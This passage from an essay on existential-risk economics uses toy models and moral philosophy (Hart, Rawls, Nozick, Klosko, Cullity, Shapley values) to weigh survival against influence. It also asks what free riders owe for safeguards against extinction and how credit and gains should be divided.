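Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, studied a similar choice that two parties face again and again. They own shares of a "pie", and in each period each of them either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to take a fixed amount of share from the other. If both try to take share, neither gains any. A party that looks one period ahead enlarges the pie only if

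s × ω > κ × (π + ω),

where s is its share, π the size of the pie, ω the amount it can add and κ the share it can take. Suppose that one move adds one unit to the pie or takes 1/32 of it. A party with a quarter of the pie stops cooperating once the pie exceeds 7 units, while one with three quarters would carry on until it exceeded 23.

The party with the smaller share therefore stops contributing first and takes share from the other, which is left to grow the pie alone. As the larger party's share falls, it also loses its reason to contribute, and growth eventually stops. Delgado-Vega and Lee found that threatening to punish a defector does not make cooperation last longer, however patient the parties are. A party that has taken some share can defend it forever, and the gain from taking share grows with the pie, while the future growth that the party gives up does not.

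Lowering the risk of extinction protects the whole future, whereas growth only adds to it. A more valuable future therefore makes survival and influence more attractive in equal measure, while a larger pie favours taking a larger share over growing the pie further. The pie model better describes what happens between coalitions once the danger has passed and they are deciding how to use what they have.

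### What the small coalition would accept

In the main example, the two coalitions could agree to spend all 100 units on survival and to fix their shares of the future in advance. The chance of survival would then rise from 2/3 to 5/6. The table shows what each coalition would gain under different agreements, where 1 is the value of certain survival with complete control.

| Arrangement | Chance of survival | Small coalition's share | Worth to the small one | Worth to the large one |
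|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Shares follow budgets | 83.3% | 20% | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Least the small one would accept | 83.3% | 26.7% | 0.222 | 0.611 |
| Equal split of the gain | 83.3% | 36.7% | 0.306 | 0.528 |
| Most the large one would concede | 83.3% | 46.7% | 0.389 | 0.444 |

The small coalition would refuse a share of 20%, although that is exactly its share of the money, because it does better by fighting for influence. Any share between 26.7% and 46.7% leaves both coalitions at least as well off as they were without an agreement. If they split the gain equally, the small coalition gets 36.7%, which is more than it would have won by fighting. (Whether it deserves that much is a separate question.)

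Both sides must also trust the agreement. The small coalition would have to stop spending on influence before it received its share, and the large one could then break its promise. A reader of *Considerations for growing the pie*, a forum post about this choice, warned that people who urge others to enlarge the pie often arrange to take it for themselves once it is ready. The reader thought free software licences showed how to prevent this, because they stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who built it.

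Christiano thought there were reasons to cooperate even without an agreement. In passages quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*, he asks the reader to imagine a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, created moments earlier. Cooperating seems sensible because the copy will probably make the same choice. He then asks how long the copy must live separately before defecting becomes reasonable. He writes that he would often cooperate even with no realistic hope that the other side would reciprocate, and that this reasoning may apply even more strongly to groups.

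In the numerical example, this argument depends on what counts as both sides making the same choice. If each coalition halves its spending on influence, their shares stay the same, the chance of survival rises to 78%, and both are better off. If each instead moves 10 units from influence to survival, the chance of survival rises to 75%, but the small coalition's share falls from a third to a quarter. That leaves it worse off, because its expected share falls from 0.222 to 0.188.

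Christiano also appeals to a veil of ignorance, which means judging an arrangement without knowing which party one will be. Someone equally likely to be either coalition would expect half of the total payoff, so would want all the money to go to survival. This argument may persuade people who care about fairness, but it gives a coalition that knows it is the small one no selfish reason to cooperate.

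His other reasons are easier to apply. He would rather work on a cause that most people consider good, because others are then more willing to help. He also gives some weight to other people's preferences, even when they differ from his own. He adds that people who want their friends to have more power may be overestimating how well those friends would use it. But he still allows for spending something on one's own share, if only to avoid being an easy victim.

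### Buying influence that lasts

The model assumes that money buys influence and that the influence lasts. Plenty of evidence shows that outside pressure can change people's values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon church, which turned against polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain. But in both cases a stronger party changed a weaker one, so they are poor evidence that a small coalition can buy influence cheaply, unless it first wins over someone powerful.

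Such changes may not last, either. People have strong practical reasons to go along with the values around them, since unusual views make it harder to trade and cooperate, but those reasons can disappear. Forethought also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Converts who accept a coalition's values today may likewise end up far from them after much more thought.

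Influence would last much longer if it became locked in. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses this term for events that make a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution effectively permanent, and suggests that such events could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today. Examples include the creation of a permanent world government and the allocation of resources in space. The development of artificial general intelligence could be another, particularly if people hand over control to AI systems, willingly or not. Today's rich countries and large companies would have an advantage in these events, but a small group in the right position when the rules are written might make gains far out of proportion to its size.

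The model's conclusion holds even if lock-in is unlikely. Suppose influence bought today has only a 5% chance of lasting, and that if later events cancel it, the small coalition gets a fifth of the future, in line with its budget. The small coalition would still put 15.4 of its 20 units into influence, while the large coalition would put in only 4.6 of its 80. The chance of survival would then be 80%, about three percentage points lower than if both spent everything on survival. If the chance of lasting influence were 10%, the small coalition would again spend nothing on survival. Doubts about permanence therefore greatly reduce the harm from the contest for influence, but the small coalition still has a reason to hold back from spending on survival.

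### How much a larger share is worth

The model also assumes that doubling someone's share of the future doubles its value to them. This assumption fits Bob better than it fits most people. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life gains enormously from surviving but very little from controlling a second galaxy.

Suppose the small coalition values survival for its own sake, apart from any share of the future that it controls. If the large coalition still spends 40 on survival and 40 on influence, the small one would begin to spend on survival once it valued survival itself as highly as controlling the entire future. Most people probably do value it that highly, since they have no plans for the entire future. They would still have the ordinary incentive to let a larger group fund survival, but they would have little interest in influencing distant events.

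A coalition may also like what the other one would do with the future. If the small coalition thinks a world controlled by the large one would be at least half as good as one it controlled itself, it does better to start spending on survival. The incentive to spend on influence is therefore strongest for groups like Bob's, that see almost every future but their own as worthless. Groups that merely prefer their own tax policy or style of government should care far more about whether there is a future at all.

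Experiments suggest that wealth can weaken people's desire to win. Baik and colleagues had groups of three students compete for a prize of 180 tokens, with each student's chance of winning equal to their share of the total bids. For players who cared only about expected money, the best bid was 40 tokens whatever their budget. The average bid was 46 with a budget of 90 tokens a round, rose to 70 with a budget of 180, and fell back to 46 with 540.

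Another set of players had a budget of 180 plus a fixed payment that they couldn't bid. They too bid less than players with the same budget and no extra payment, which suggests that the prize matters less to people who already have plenty. A rich coalition might likewise care less about influence and spend more on survival. But the prize was worth a few pounds, so the experiment is weak evidence of how anyone would compete for control of the future.

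Even immense wealth might not end competition for resources, because people who had satisfied their selfish wants could still compete to serve different moral aims. Forethought points out that some selfish wants may never fade, at least when many people share them. If many people want to be the richest, for example, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

Value itself may also have an upper limit. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people living in freedom and peace. Forethought finds it intuitive that a guarantee of this utopia is better than a 0.1% chance of an even better future, however good, with a 99.9% chance of extinction. If a coalition could achieve almost everything it wants with a thousandth of the universe, it would have little reason to fight over the rest and would gain much more from a higher chance of survival.

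A group whose values mainly forbid something may also need only a small share of the future. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* lists, as one argument for such advocacy, that fairly little concern for suffering might achieve a lot. If so, the first bit of influence is very valuable and further influence is worth much less. A tiny coalition would then still spend on influence first, but it would switch to spending on survival sooner than the model implies.

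### When others already pay for survival

A small coalition does little harm by buying influence if others, acting in their own interest, have already made survival likely. If governments have already spent 200 units on survival for their own reasons, humanity has a 91% chance of surviving, and both coalitions in the example would spend their entire budgets on influence. An agreement to spend all 100 units on survival instead would raise that chance only to about 94%.

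Reducing Suffering emphasizes this possibility. The essay argues that almost everyone wants to prevent extinction because they care about their own lives, their children and their society. Governments also do much relevant work under other names, such as biosecurity and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and its author expected them to do more as smaller catastrophes alarmed the public. The essay says the total risk would hardly change even if every effective altruist stopped working on extinction overnight.

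This defence relies on citizens' interest in staying alive leading governments to spend enough on survival, which has not yet happened. Governments prepared poorly for pandemics, and they spend far less on the risk from AI than Jones's estimates would justify. They may also be unable to learn from smaller catastrophes, since the first catastrophe of a new kind could be the fatal one.

The case for spending on survival depends on how much survival the money would buy compared with what else it could do. Effective altruists' small effect on the total risk doesn't settle this either, because the movement is small and any effect it has will be small compared with the whole problem. The essay also mentions that such decisions can spread. If someone moves their money from extinction work to a pet cause, and nine friends do the same for nine other causes, extinction work loses ten times that person's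 own contribution. The author thought it implausible that one person's choice would usually have so much effect on people with different values.

### The case for a division of labour

Some of the spending that looks like a bid for influence may improve the future for nearly everyone. Forethought divides the value of an action into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 marks the world without the action, and 1 marks the world with it. The first part of the action's value comes from making survival more likely, and the second from making the future better if humanity survives.

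To show that the second part can matter more, Forethought imagines a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. The world government would be the worse choice despite being safer, because the expected value of the future would fall from 0.99 to 0.95.

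This is part of a wider argument that the quality of the future deserves as much attention as survival. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought reports that MacAskill expects a surviving humanity to achieve only 5% to 10% of the value it could. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of that value, the expected value of the future is 8% of its potential. Removing all the remaining risk would raise this to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%. The comparison leaves out cost, and nobody knows whether doubling the quality is easier than removing the risk.

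If large coalitions will fund survival because their members want to live, a small coalition with unusual expertise in ethics or institutions may do more good by improving the quality of the future. Doing so need not be objectionable free-riding. In the two-coalition example, making the whole future 10% better would be worth as much to both coalitions as raising the chance of survival from 66.7% to 73.3%, so the large coalition should be equally grateful for either.

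But the small coalition has little incentive to make the future better for everyone, because it gains from doing so only in proportion to its share, as it does when it pays for survival. Its incentives still favour buying a larger share for itself, and it can easily describe that as improving the future, especially if it sincerely believes that its values are best.

A small coalition has one reason to keep some influence that is good even from others' point of view. Forethought doubts that most people will converge on the right moral view, and thinks a very good future is most likely to come from people with different values trading and compromising. A group needs some share of the future to have anything to trade, and in the model, a small coalition that spent everything on survival without an agreement would have no share.

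Some measures that Forethought recommends would not favour those who pay for them. They include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and arrangements that stop any one country or company from dominating advanced AI. A small coalition that pays for a ban on early claims also gives up its own chance to make one. If it instead pays to put its own members in charge of allocating those resources, its rivals have good reason to treat the spending as a bid for power, even if the coalition says it wants to make the future better.

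## What free riders owe after success, and what is left after failure

In an earlier example, one large country spent $30bn on safety, while ten small countries paid nothing and gained $19bn each. Each small country's proportional payment would have been $1.5bn. Keeping that money was in its interest, but that doesn't mean it had a right to keep it. If humanity survives, the large country may ask each small country for the $1.5bn, or argue that the small countries should get less of the wealth that follows.

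### The principle of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known argument for such a debt in 1955. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, quotes Hart's claim that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed the idea in 1964 and called it the principle of fair play. Applied to a safeguard against extinction, the argument runs as follows:

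1. Several parties cooperate in a scheme that makes everyone safer.
2. They bear the cost of it.
3. Another party benefits from what they do.
4. That party can afford to pay its share.
5. It therefore has a duty to pay its share.

The fourth premise is not in the passages that Simmons quotes, but a duty to pay makes little sense for someone who can't.

Rawls also supposed that the benefits depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, but Simmons sees no need for this condition. Suppose a community bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents ignored the ban. Simmons thinks a resident who waters anyway still takes advantage of the others. If that is right, a small coalition can't excuse itself by saying the safeguard would have existed without its money.

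The usual explanation for why free-riding is wrong even when it leaves nobody worse off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is unfair, because free riders give themselves a privilege while relying on others not to do the same. In the example with eleven countries, free-riding also costs the large country money, since a small country's $1.5bn would have saved it the same amount.

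The first premise is more problematic. Hart and Rawls were thinking of people who accept a burden together. The large country spent $30bn because the added safety was worth $190bn to it, and it would have spent the same amount if no other country had existed. It followed no rule that it now asks others to follow. Ten countries that agree to split the cost and keep their word have a better claim under the principle than one country that protects itself and happens to protect everyone else. The argument fits NATO's jointly financed pipelines well, and better than it fits NASA's asteroid search, which Congress justified by the welfare and security of the United States.

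### Benefits that nobody asked for

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people can't put others in their debt by pressing benefits on them. *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (Klosko, 1987) recounts one of his examples, in which neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the area, and each of 364 people runs it for a day. One more neighbour has enjoyed the broadcasts but would rather not give up a day. Nozick thinks this person is entitled to refuse.

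Rawls's version of the principle avoids the example because it applies only to people who have accepted the benefits. Simmons illustrates the difference with a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. The man benefits without accepting anything. On Simmons's first, rough account, wanting a benefit when it comes is enough to accept it. Most people want to survive, so they might owe something for a successful asteroid deflection even though they could not decline its benefit. Klosko reports that Simmons also requires people to know that a cooperative scheme produced the benefit, which would excuse anyone who had never heard of the safeguard.

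Klosko thinks that people can have a duty to help provide a good they never accepted, if the good is important enough. He observes that Nozick's examples all involve goods that people can easily do without. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, but one of them would prefer to go about his business. Klosko thinks that this man has a duty to serve, although he never agreed to the scheme and can't avoid its protection. The duty holds only if the good is worth the burden of providing it, the good is indispensable to an acceptable life, and the scheme distributes burdens and benefits fairly.

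Survival is indispensable, but it can be hard to know whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost. Klosko doubts that a citizen of ancient Melos had a duty to help resist an Athenian force that was almost certain to win. "Hopeless causes require volunteers," he writes. Few measures against extinction are that hopeless, and even a small reduction in the risk can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But Klosko requires the benefits to clearly outweigh the burdens, and in a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on the risk from AI was zero. A duty to help deflect an asteroid on a known course is therefore easier to defend than a duty to help fund an untested research programme.

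Cullity (1995), in *Moral free riding*, looks for a test that separates reasonable demands from predatory ones. In one example, a man leaves his shoes outside his new house, and elves repair them overnight and send him a bill. In another, all but one of the fishermen on a polluted lake agree to stop polluting it and pay to clean it up. The remaining fisherman says he never asked for their help. Cullity thinks the man with the shoes may refuse to pay but the fisherman may not.

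The difference is what would happen if everyone had to meet demands of the same kind. Making people pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price would make commerce so inefficient that nearly everyone would be poorer, whereas requiring fair sacrifices to protect a shared livelihood would make nearly everyone better off. Cullity concludes that refusing to pay is unfair when the scheme leaves the person better off even after paying, when enforcing all similar demands would not make nearly everyone worse off, and when the person is not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

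Some readers will see nothing unfair in the fisherman's refusal. Cullity answers them by starting from someone who rides a bus without paying. Cullity thinks she acts unfairly because she makes an exception of herself while relying on other people's payments, which the fisherman also does. Harm can't explain the unfairness, because she harms nobody. Nor can her intention to take the ride, which the paying passengers share. She needn't even have planned to avoid the fare, since it is also unfair to board expecting to pay, find that no conductor comes, and then decide to keep quiet. A follower of Nozick could reply that the cases differ because the passenger can get off the bus, whereas nobody can leave the planet.

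Cullity's test supports an agreed scheme for sharing the cost of survival, since nearly everyone would gain from a general practice of paying for such schemes. It gives much less support to a country that chooses a safeguard by itself and bills the others afterwards. If every country could do that, each would have a reason to build safeguards that suited its own industries and charge the rest of the world. A large country that wants a claim on the others should therefore ask them before it pays.

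Even a valid claim doesn't entitle the payer to collect by force. Cullity argues that if the fishermen could enforce their own complaint, everyone else with a complaint could do the same, and nearly everyone would be worse off than if they left enforcement to the police. States have no police force above them to do this for them. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) note in *Longtermist political philosophy* that even Nozick thought property rights might give way when necessary to prevent "catastrophic moral horrors". That exception could justify taxing people to prevent extinction, but not collecting from them once the danger had passed.

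### When a non-contributor has an excuse

A poor country has the most obvious excuse for not paying. Suppose two countries have 50 million people each, and a scheme that divides costs by the number of lives protected charges each of them $1.5bn. If income per head is $60,000 in one and $1,000 in the other, the payment is 0.05% of the first country's national income and 3% of the second's.

In Cullity's example, a poor resident doesn't have to pay for an expensive pavement-cleaning service if he would be worse off with clean pavements and a bill than with neither. This partly excuses the poor country, but most people would rather be alive and poorer than dead, so it could still owe something by this test. The requirement of fair distribution protects it more. If every country pays 0.05% of its income, the poor country owes $25 million.

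Those who didn't create a danger may still owe something for its removal, because the principle bases the debt on benefit, not guilt. Nobody creates an asteroid, but everyone gains if it is deflected. The case is different when those asking for money created the danger. Suppose other countries build technologies that give humanity a 10% chance of extinction, then spend enough on safeguards to reduce this to 0.5%. A country that values its survival at $200bn loses $20bn from the danger and regains $19bn from the safeguards. It is still $1bn worse off than before the technologies were built, so it has no net benefit to pay for.

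Cullity's own rule is a little narrower. It counts only the harms that others cause by taking part in the scheme, for example if the treatment that saves the fish makes the lake unsafe to swim in, so it leaves out the harms that made the scheme necessary. But it would be strange if people could put others in their debt by endangering them and then partly undoing the damage.

A group may sincerely believe that the risk was negligible. Klosko would excuse it only if that belief was reasonable, since he asks what members of a community regard, or should regard, as necessary to an acceptable life. It might be reasonable to doubt an estimate of the risk from AI, but not to deny that an asteroid is on its way after observatories in several countries have tracked it. Success doesn't settle such disputes, because if no catastrophe happens, contributors can credit the safeguard while doubters can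 say there was nothing to prevent. Doubters who refused to contribute would be more convincing if they had said beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

A group that had no say in the scheme may have a fair complaint and still owe something. Rawls held that only just schemes create duties of fair play. Simmons thinks this would excuse too many people, since a member who gets a fair share of the benefits could refuse to contribute merely because the scheme treats somebody else badly. He suggests that each member might owe in proportion to the benefits the scheme allots it. A group with 10% of the people but only 2% of the benefits would then bear 2% of the burden.

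Cullity adds that the refusal must itself be a way of raising the objection. A government that announces it will pay once it has a vote meets this condition, but one that objects only when asked to pay probably doesn't.

Cullity also allows that people who ignore a call for complete restraint can deserve part of the credit for a good result. Suppose a group asks all the fishermen to stop using a substance that poisons the fish in large amounts but keeps them alive in small ones. If only some stop, the fish recover, partly because the others kept using it. A company that refused to join a total ban on a useful but risky technology could make a similar defence, but only if the technology's benefits depended on some developers ignoring the ban.

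Future people benefit most from humanity's survival, but they can't pay the people who made it possible. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out that people today can't tax future generations to benefit themselves. They also think it may be unfair to expect today's rich to relieve poverty in later centuries as well as in their own, because people in those centuries may be far richer. That objection doesn't apply to preventing extinction, since later people can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before they are born.

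The present generation can pass part of the cost of a safeguard on to future people by leaving them less. For example, a government could pay for the safeguard by building fewer railways that later generations would have used. Future people could also reciprocate by protecting the generation after them. Barrett and Schmidt report that philosophers have begun to defend this indirect reciprocity, although distant generations cannot repay one another directly.

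### Dividing what survival makes possible

Countries cannot share out survival unequally, as they can the wealth that comes later. Suppose a safeguard costs $50bn, and humanity then gains $1,000bn to divide among three countries. Country A is rich, has 20% of the people, paid 90% of the cost and created 60% of the danger. Country B has 30% of the people, paid the other 10% and created the other 40%. Country C has half the people and most of the poverty, paid nothing and created none of the danger.

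| Rule | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | $900bn | $100bn | $0 |
| Equally per person | $200bn | $300bn | $500bn |
| By need, if C has 80% of the poor, B 15% and A 5% | $50bn | $150bn | $800bn |
| Equally, after A and B pay $200bn for the danger they created | $120bn | $280bn | $600bn |

In the last row, A pays $120bn and B pays $80bn into a fund that all three countries share per person.

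The principle of fair play doesn't support the first rule. Counted in lives, C received half the benefit of the safeguard, so it owes at most half the cost, or $25bn. Dividing the gains by contribution costs C a share of the future worth $500bn compared with an equal division, which is far more than it could owe for its unpaid share of the work. C also has good excuses for not contributing, since it is poor and A and B created the danger.

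One argument for equal division is that a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Taken further, the same argument leads to division by need. Barrett and Schmidt note that many theories of justice between generations require only that everyone reach a minimum standard. Such a rule would provide for C's poorest people first and leave open how to divide the rest.

Before the safeguard exists, however, these rules affect how much anyone is willing to pay for it. Suppose ten equal coalitions together value the future at 500 units, and that the chance of survival is X/(X + 20), where X is their total spending. This is the same formula as in the earlier model of influence, except that each coalition can now also keep its money for private use. Let a be the fraction of the gains that follows contributions, with the rest divided equally. A coalition that spends x then gets

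500 × X/(X + 20) × [a × x/X + (1 − a)/10] − x.

Each coalition spends until another unit would cost it more than it gets back.

| Part of the gains that follows contributions | Total spending | Chance of survival | Value left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 37% | 172 |
| A fifth | 80 | 80% | 320 |
| All | 432 | 96% | 46 |

If the coalitions divide all the gains equally, they face the ordinary free-rider problem and spend much too little. If they divide all the gains according to contributions, they spend too much, because each tries to win a larger share from the others. This gives the highest chance of survival, but the contest uses up nearly all the value of the future. The best result comes from tying a fifth of the gains to contributions. A coalition that contributes nothing then gets 8% of the gains instead of 10%, which is enough of a loss to make contributing worthwhile.

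These figures depend on the invented numbers and on the assumption that people can divide the whole value of the future. Part of that value is being alive, which free riders keep however the rest is divided. If being alive makes up half the total, people would have to divide two fifths of the rest according to contributions to produce the same spending. The coalitions must also believe the rule will be followed when they decide how much to pay, and they must agree on what counts as a contribution.

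A rule based on need gives a poor country little reason to pay for survival, since it will get most of the gains anyway. Charging those who created the danger discourages people from adding to it, but doesn't help with risks nobody created, such as asteroids.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, was an early plan for sharing the gains from AI. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. The promise costs little when it is made, because few companies expect to earn so much. If a company thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2,000bn and promises to give away half, the expected cost is $1bn.

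People who had done nothing for AI safety could benefit from such a clause, so it gives them no reason to contribute. But it could weaken the incentive to race. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each would gain 7 in safety by joining its rival's pause but could earn 10 by being the only one to continue. If the clause made a company give away 40% of that 10, continuing alone would earn it only 6, and each company would rather join the pause. This assumes that the prize is large enough to trigger the clause, that the company places no value on the money it gives away, and that someone can enforce the clause.

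### If nobody survives

After extinction, nobody is left to repay or punish. A law that fines a company for wiping out humanity would not deter the company, however large the fine, because no court would be left to collect it.

If humanity survives, a court could still punish people for having taken the risk. Suppose a company expects to earn $10bn from an experiment that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If everyone dies, the company will neither earn the profit nor pay a fine. If a court is certain to fine it more than $10bn should humanity survive, the company has no financial reason to run the experiment. But it would be hard for the court to prove that an experiment in which nothing went wrong had carried a 10% risk, and the company could argue that the real risk was close to zero.

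The principle of fair play also barely applies to people who refused to pay for a failed effort, because they owe nothing for a benefit they never received. Cullity, in *Public goods and fairness*, holds that it can still be wrong to be unwilling to pay for public goods that one never receives. On this view, people may deserve blame for their unwillingness even if the safeguard fails and nobody is left to blame them.

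If no one contributed, it is hard to say who wronged whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people could bring a catastrophe on themselves without anyone acting wrongly, because none of them relied on a sacrifice by the others. Its example is the popular but possibly untrue story that the Easter Islanders destroyed their civilisation by using up their resources. Those who took part had no complaint against one another, but the last generation could complain that earlier ones had left it too little. Children alive at the time of an extinction would have a similar complaint, since they had no chance to prevent it.

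People who would have been born later are a harder case. Barrett and Schmidt ask to whom we have acted unjustly if no future people come to exist. They suggest that we may have impersonal duties, owed to no one in particular, to make the world better or more just. But such a duty gives no one a claim to compensation.

### If some people survive

Survivors of a catastrophe can still make claims on what is left, but they may be in very unequal positions. Suppose a rich country paid for most of the failed safeguard and loses 2% of its people, while a poor country that paid nothing loses 40%. Dividing what is left according to contribution would favour the rich country, while dividing it according to need would favour the poor one. If the rich country had suffered the heavier losses, both rules might favour it. Heavier losses in the poor country seem more likely, at least for disease, since Barrett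 and Schmidt note that the burdens of pandemics tend to fall on disadvantaged people.

The survivors may also disagree about whether the safeguard failed. If it cut deaths from 70% of the population to 40%, half of those still alive would have died without it. No one can identify which half, so a fair payment would have to come from all survivors who can afford it. The payment would have to go to the families or successors of contributors who had died, and some of those contributors may have left neither.

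Penalties can deter people from causing partial catastrophes, but not enough. A company can't pay more than it owns. If it is worth $1,000bn and has a 1% chance of causing $50,000bn of damage, the expected damage is $500bn but the expected fine is at most $10bn. The directors may fear prison more than a fine on the company, but only if they expect to survive the disaster and the courts to still be working after it.

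Some coalitions might even gain in relative terms. If a catastrophe destroys half of everyone else's wealth and spares a remote coalition that owned 1% of the world's wealth, its share rises to almost 2%. It would probably still be worse off, because it would lose trading partners and much of the world's knowledge. But a coalition that cares mainly about its share of the future would have less reason to help prevent such a disaster, and afterward it might be too powerful for the others to punish.

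### If a tyranny lasts

A lasting tyranny can reward the people who helped to create it. Barrett and Schmidt cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that AI surveillance and longer lives could help dictators keep power for a very long time. They observe that people who benefit from unjust inequalities of power tend to shape institutions in their own interest. The regime would then control the courts that might have punished its supporters, and would be most likely to punish the people who had tried to prevent its rise.

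Suppose that someone who helps a would-be tyrant receives a reward R if the regime lasts and a penalty F if it falls. If the chance that it lasts is q, helping pays when

q × R > (1 − q) × F.

If a regime has an even chance of lasting, a penalty slightly larger than the reward for supporting it is enough to deter. If it has a 90% chance of lasting, the penalty must be more than nine times the reward. The threat of later punishment therefore deters least when permanent tyranny is most likely. The threat can also help entrench a regime already in power, because supporters who expect punishment if the regime falls will fight harder to preserve it.

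A tyrant could appeal to fair play by protecting subjects from pandemics and nuclear war, then demanding obedience in return for a good that no one can do without. Rawls's requirement that the scheme be just would defeat this demand. So would Klosko's view that obligations to a scheme end when it no longer distributes costs and benefits fairly. Without some such condition, the argument that free riders should help pay for survival could also imply that they must obey whoever provided it.

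## How credit and blame are assigned

A coalition that wants a larger share of the gains because it helped prevent extinction has to show that its help made a difference. Survival alone is weak evidence of that, since humanity would probably have survived anyway. Even when everyone agrees that an effort worked, the contributors can disagree about how much credit each deserves.

### How little survival reveals

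Suppose the risk of extinction over some period is 10%, and an effort either cuts it to 5% or does nothing. An observer begins by thinking these equally likely. If humanity survives, the probability that the effort worked rises from 50% to only

(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51.4%.

Extinction would be more informative, since it would lower the probability to 33.3%, but nobody would be left to draw the conclusion.

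Waiting for more evidence doesn't help much. If the effort and the risk stayed the same in every period, the observer would need 41 periods of survival to become 90% confident that the effort worked. Even if it did work, humanity would have only a 12% chance of surviving that long.

Survival is better evidence that an effort worked when the danger was great. If the effort either cut the risk from 90% to 10% or did nothing, survival would raise the probability that it worked from 50% to 90%. People who disagree about how great the danger was will therefore also disagree about how strong that evidence is.

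Other evidence can sometimes show whether an intervention prevented a disaster. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit before and after a spacecraft hits it, and calculate where the asteroid would have gone without the impact. Investigators can't make a comparable calculation for a pathogen that was never released. Even if they uncover a plot or a contained leak, they still have to guess how far the pathogen would have spread.

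In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh compares prevention to insurance that costs money now and may never visibly pay out. He notes that many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020, despite the warnings from SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks. A minister who had bought the equipment in 2015 would have had few visible results to point to by 2019.

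This makes prestige a weaker motive for small coalitions to contribute. A ranking by spending, like the one for foreign aid, would give contributors as much credit for a useless safeguard as for a good one.

### Two ways to divide one success

A contributor's counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. The Shapley value, introduced by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a contributor's average added value over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

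Suppose a large country supplies a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid, and two small countries, A and B, each run a tracking station. The mission is worth 100 and needs both the spacecraft and data from at least one station.

If all three contribute, they could have joined in six orders. In four of these, the large country joins after at least one small country and makes the mission possible. In the other two, the large country joins first, and the second country to join makes the mission possible. That country is A in one order and B in the other. The large country's Shapley value is therefore four sixths of 100, and each small country's is one sixth of 100.

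| Who contributes | Measure | Large country | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Counterfactual credit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Large country and A | Counterfactual credit | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Large country and A | Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 0 |

B's counterfactual credit is zero whether or not it runs its station. If B contributes, A's credit falls from 100 to zero, although A's work is unchanged. A small coalition that wants recognition has no reason to join under counterfactual credit. With Shapley values, B gains 16.7 by contributing.

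But if A's station is certain to work, B's data add nothing, and the Shapley value reduces A's credit to reward B for wasted effort. If each station instead has an independent 80% chance of working, B raises the mission's chance of success from 80% to 96%. B's counterfactual credit is then 16 if judged before the launch, but zero if judged once A's station is known to have worked.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues for the Shapley value as the only measure with four attractive properties: the contributors' credits add up to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, a party that never adds anything gets none, and the credit for two steps together is the sum of the credit for each. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so neither made a counterfactual difference. Their counterfactual credits therefore add up to zero, while the Shapley value gives each of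 them half.

In another of Sempere's examples, which has the same structure as the asteroid mission, an organisation needs one employee and has several qualified applicants. With two applicants, the organisation gets 66.7 out of 100 and each applicant gets 16.7. In general, the organisation gets n/(n + 1) of the total when there are n applicants, so with seven it gets 87.5. (Sempere gives 85.7, which is the figure for six.) In the asteroid mission, if ten small countries had suitable tracking stations and all took part, each would get 0.9.

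The result also depends on who counts as a party. If the large country's space agency and defence ministry count as separate parties, and the mission needs both, they get 41.7 each, or 83.3 together, and A and B fall to 8.3 each. If A and B instead count as one party, they get 50 between them. Sempere finds the same effect in a vaccination campaign where a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000 people. The charity gets credit for 250,000 if the government counts as a single party, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies. Coalitions that expect to be rewarded for their credit would therefore have a reason to dispute who counts as a separate party.

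A free rider might claim credit for being willing to pay. In another of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. The British aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets if the foundation had not acted, and has no other use for the money. The calculation gives the foundation credit for $750,000 and the department credit for $250,000, although the department spent nothing. To avoid this, the calculation must compare what the parties actually contributed, which is why B gets zero in the table when it does nothing.

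Calculating Shapley values also takes a lot of information. Three parties can form eight combinations, including the empty one, while thirty can form more than a billion. Sempere suggests approximating the answer when there are many parties. Even then, someone has to estimate what each combination would have achieved, though only one of them happened.

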